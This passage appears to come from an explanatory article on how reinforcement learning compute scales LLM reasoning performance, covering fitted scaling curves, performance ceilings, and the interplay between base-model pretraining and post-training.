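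They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The test problems were new but came from the same collection as the training problems, so the results are better evidence of improvement at that kind of problem than of improvement in reasoning generally. However, scores on a separate competition test also rose steadily.

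*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, after most runs have stopped. Before that, a simpler rule works well: each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The rule's predictions were reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

The ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve depends partly on the training method. Khatri and colleagues found that it rose when they let the model write longer answers, used larger batches or calculated the last layer more precisely. If reinforcement learning only surfaces abilities, it should stop helping once it has brought out all the latent ability in the base model. But a plateau in one run shows only how far that method can take the model, and another method might take the same model further.

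The base model still matters a great deal. When Khatri and colleagues applied their method to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its projected ceiling was much higher. The two models also differ in design and presumably in pretraining data, so size may not fully explain the gap. Still, this result fits the complementary view better than the idea that post-training compute can simply replace pretraining.

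Using a lot of compute for reinforcement learning doesn't show that it adds new abilities. Most of the compute goes into generating attempts, and a developer might need millions of them to find a small change that makes an existing ability reliable. For particular skills, the amount of compute used in tuning, whether small or large, is a poor guide to how much the tuning taught the model.

To separate the effects of pretraining scale and post-training scale, researchers have to vary both across a range of models with the same kind of data. Khatri and colleagues leave this to future work. Shen and colleagues have done it, but mainly for chess and with models of at most a billion parameters.
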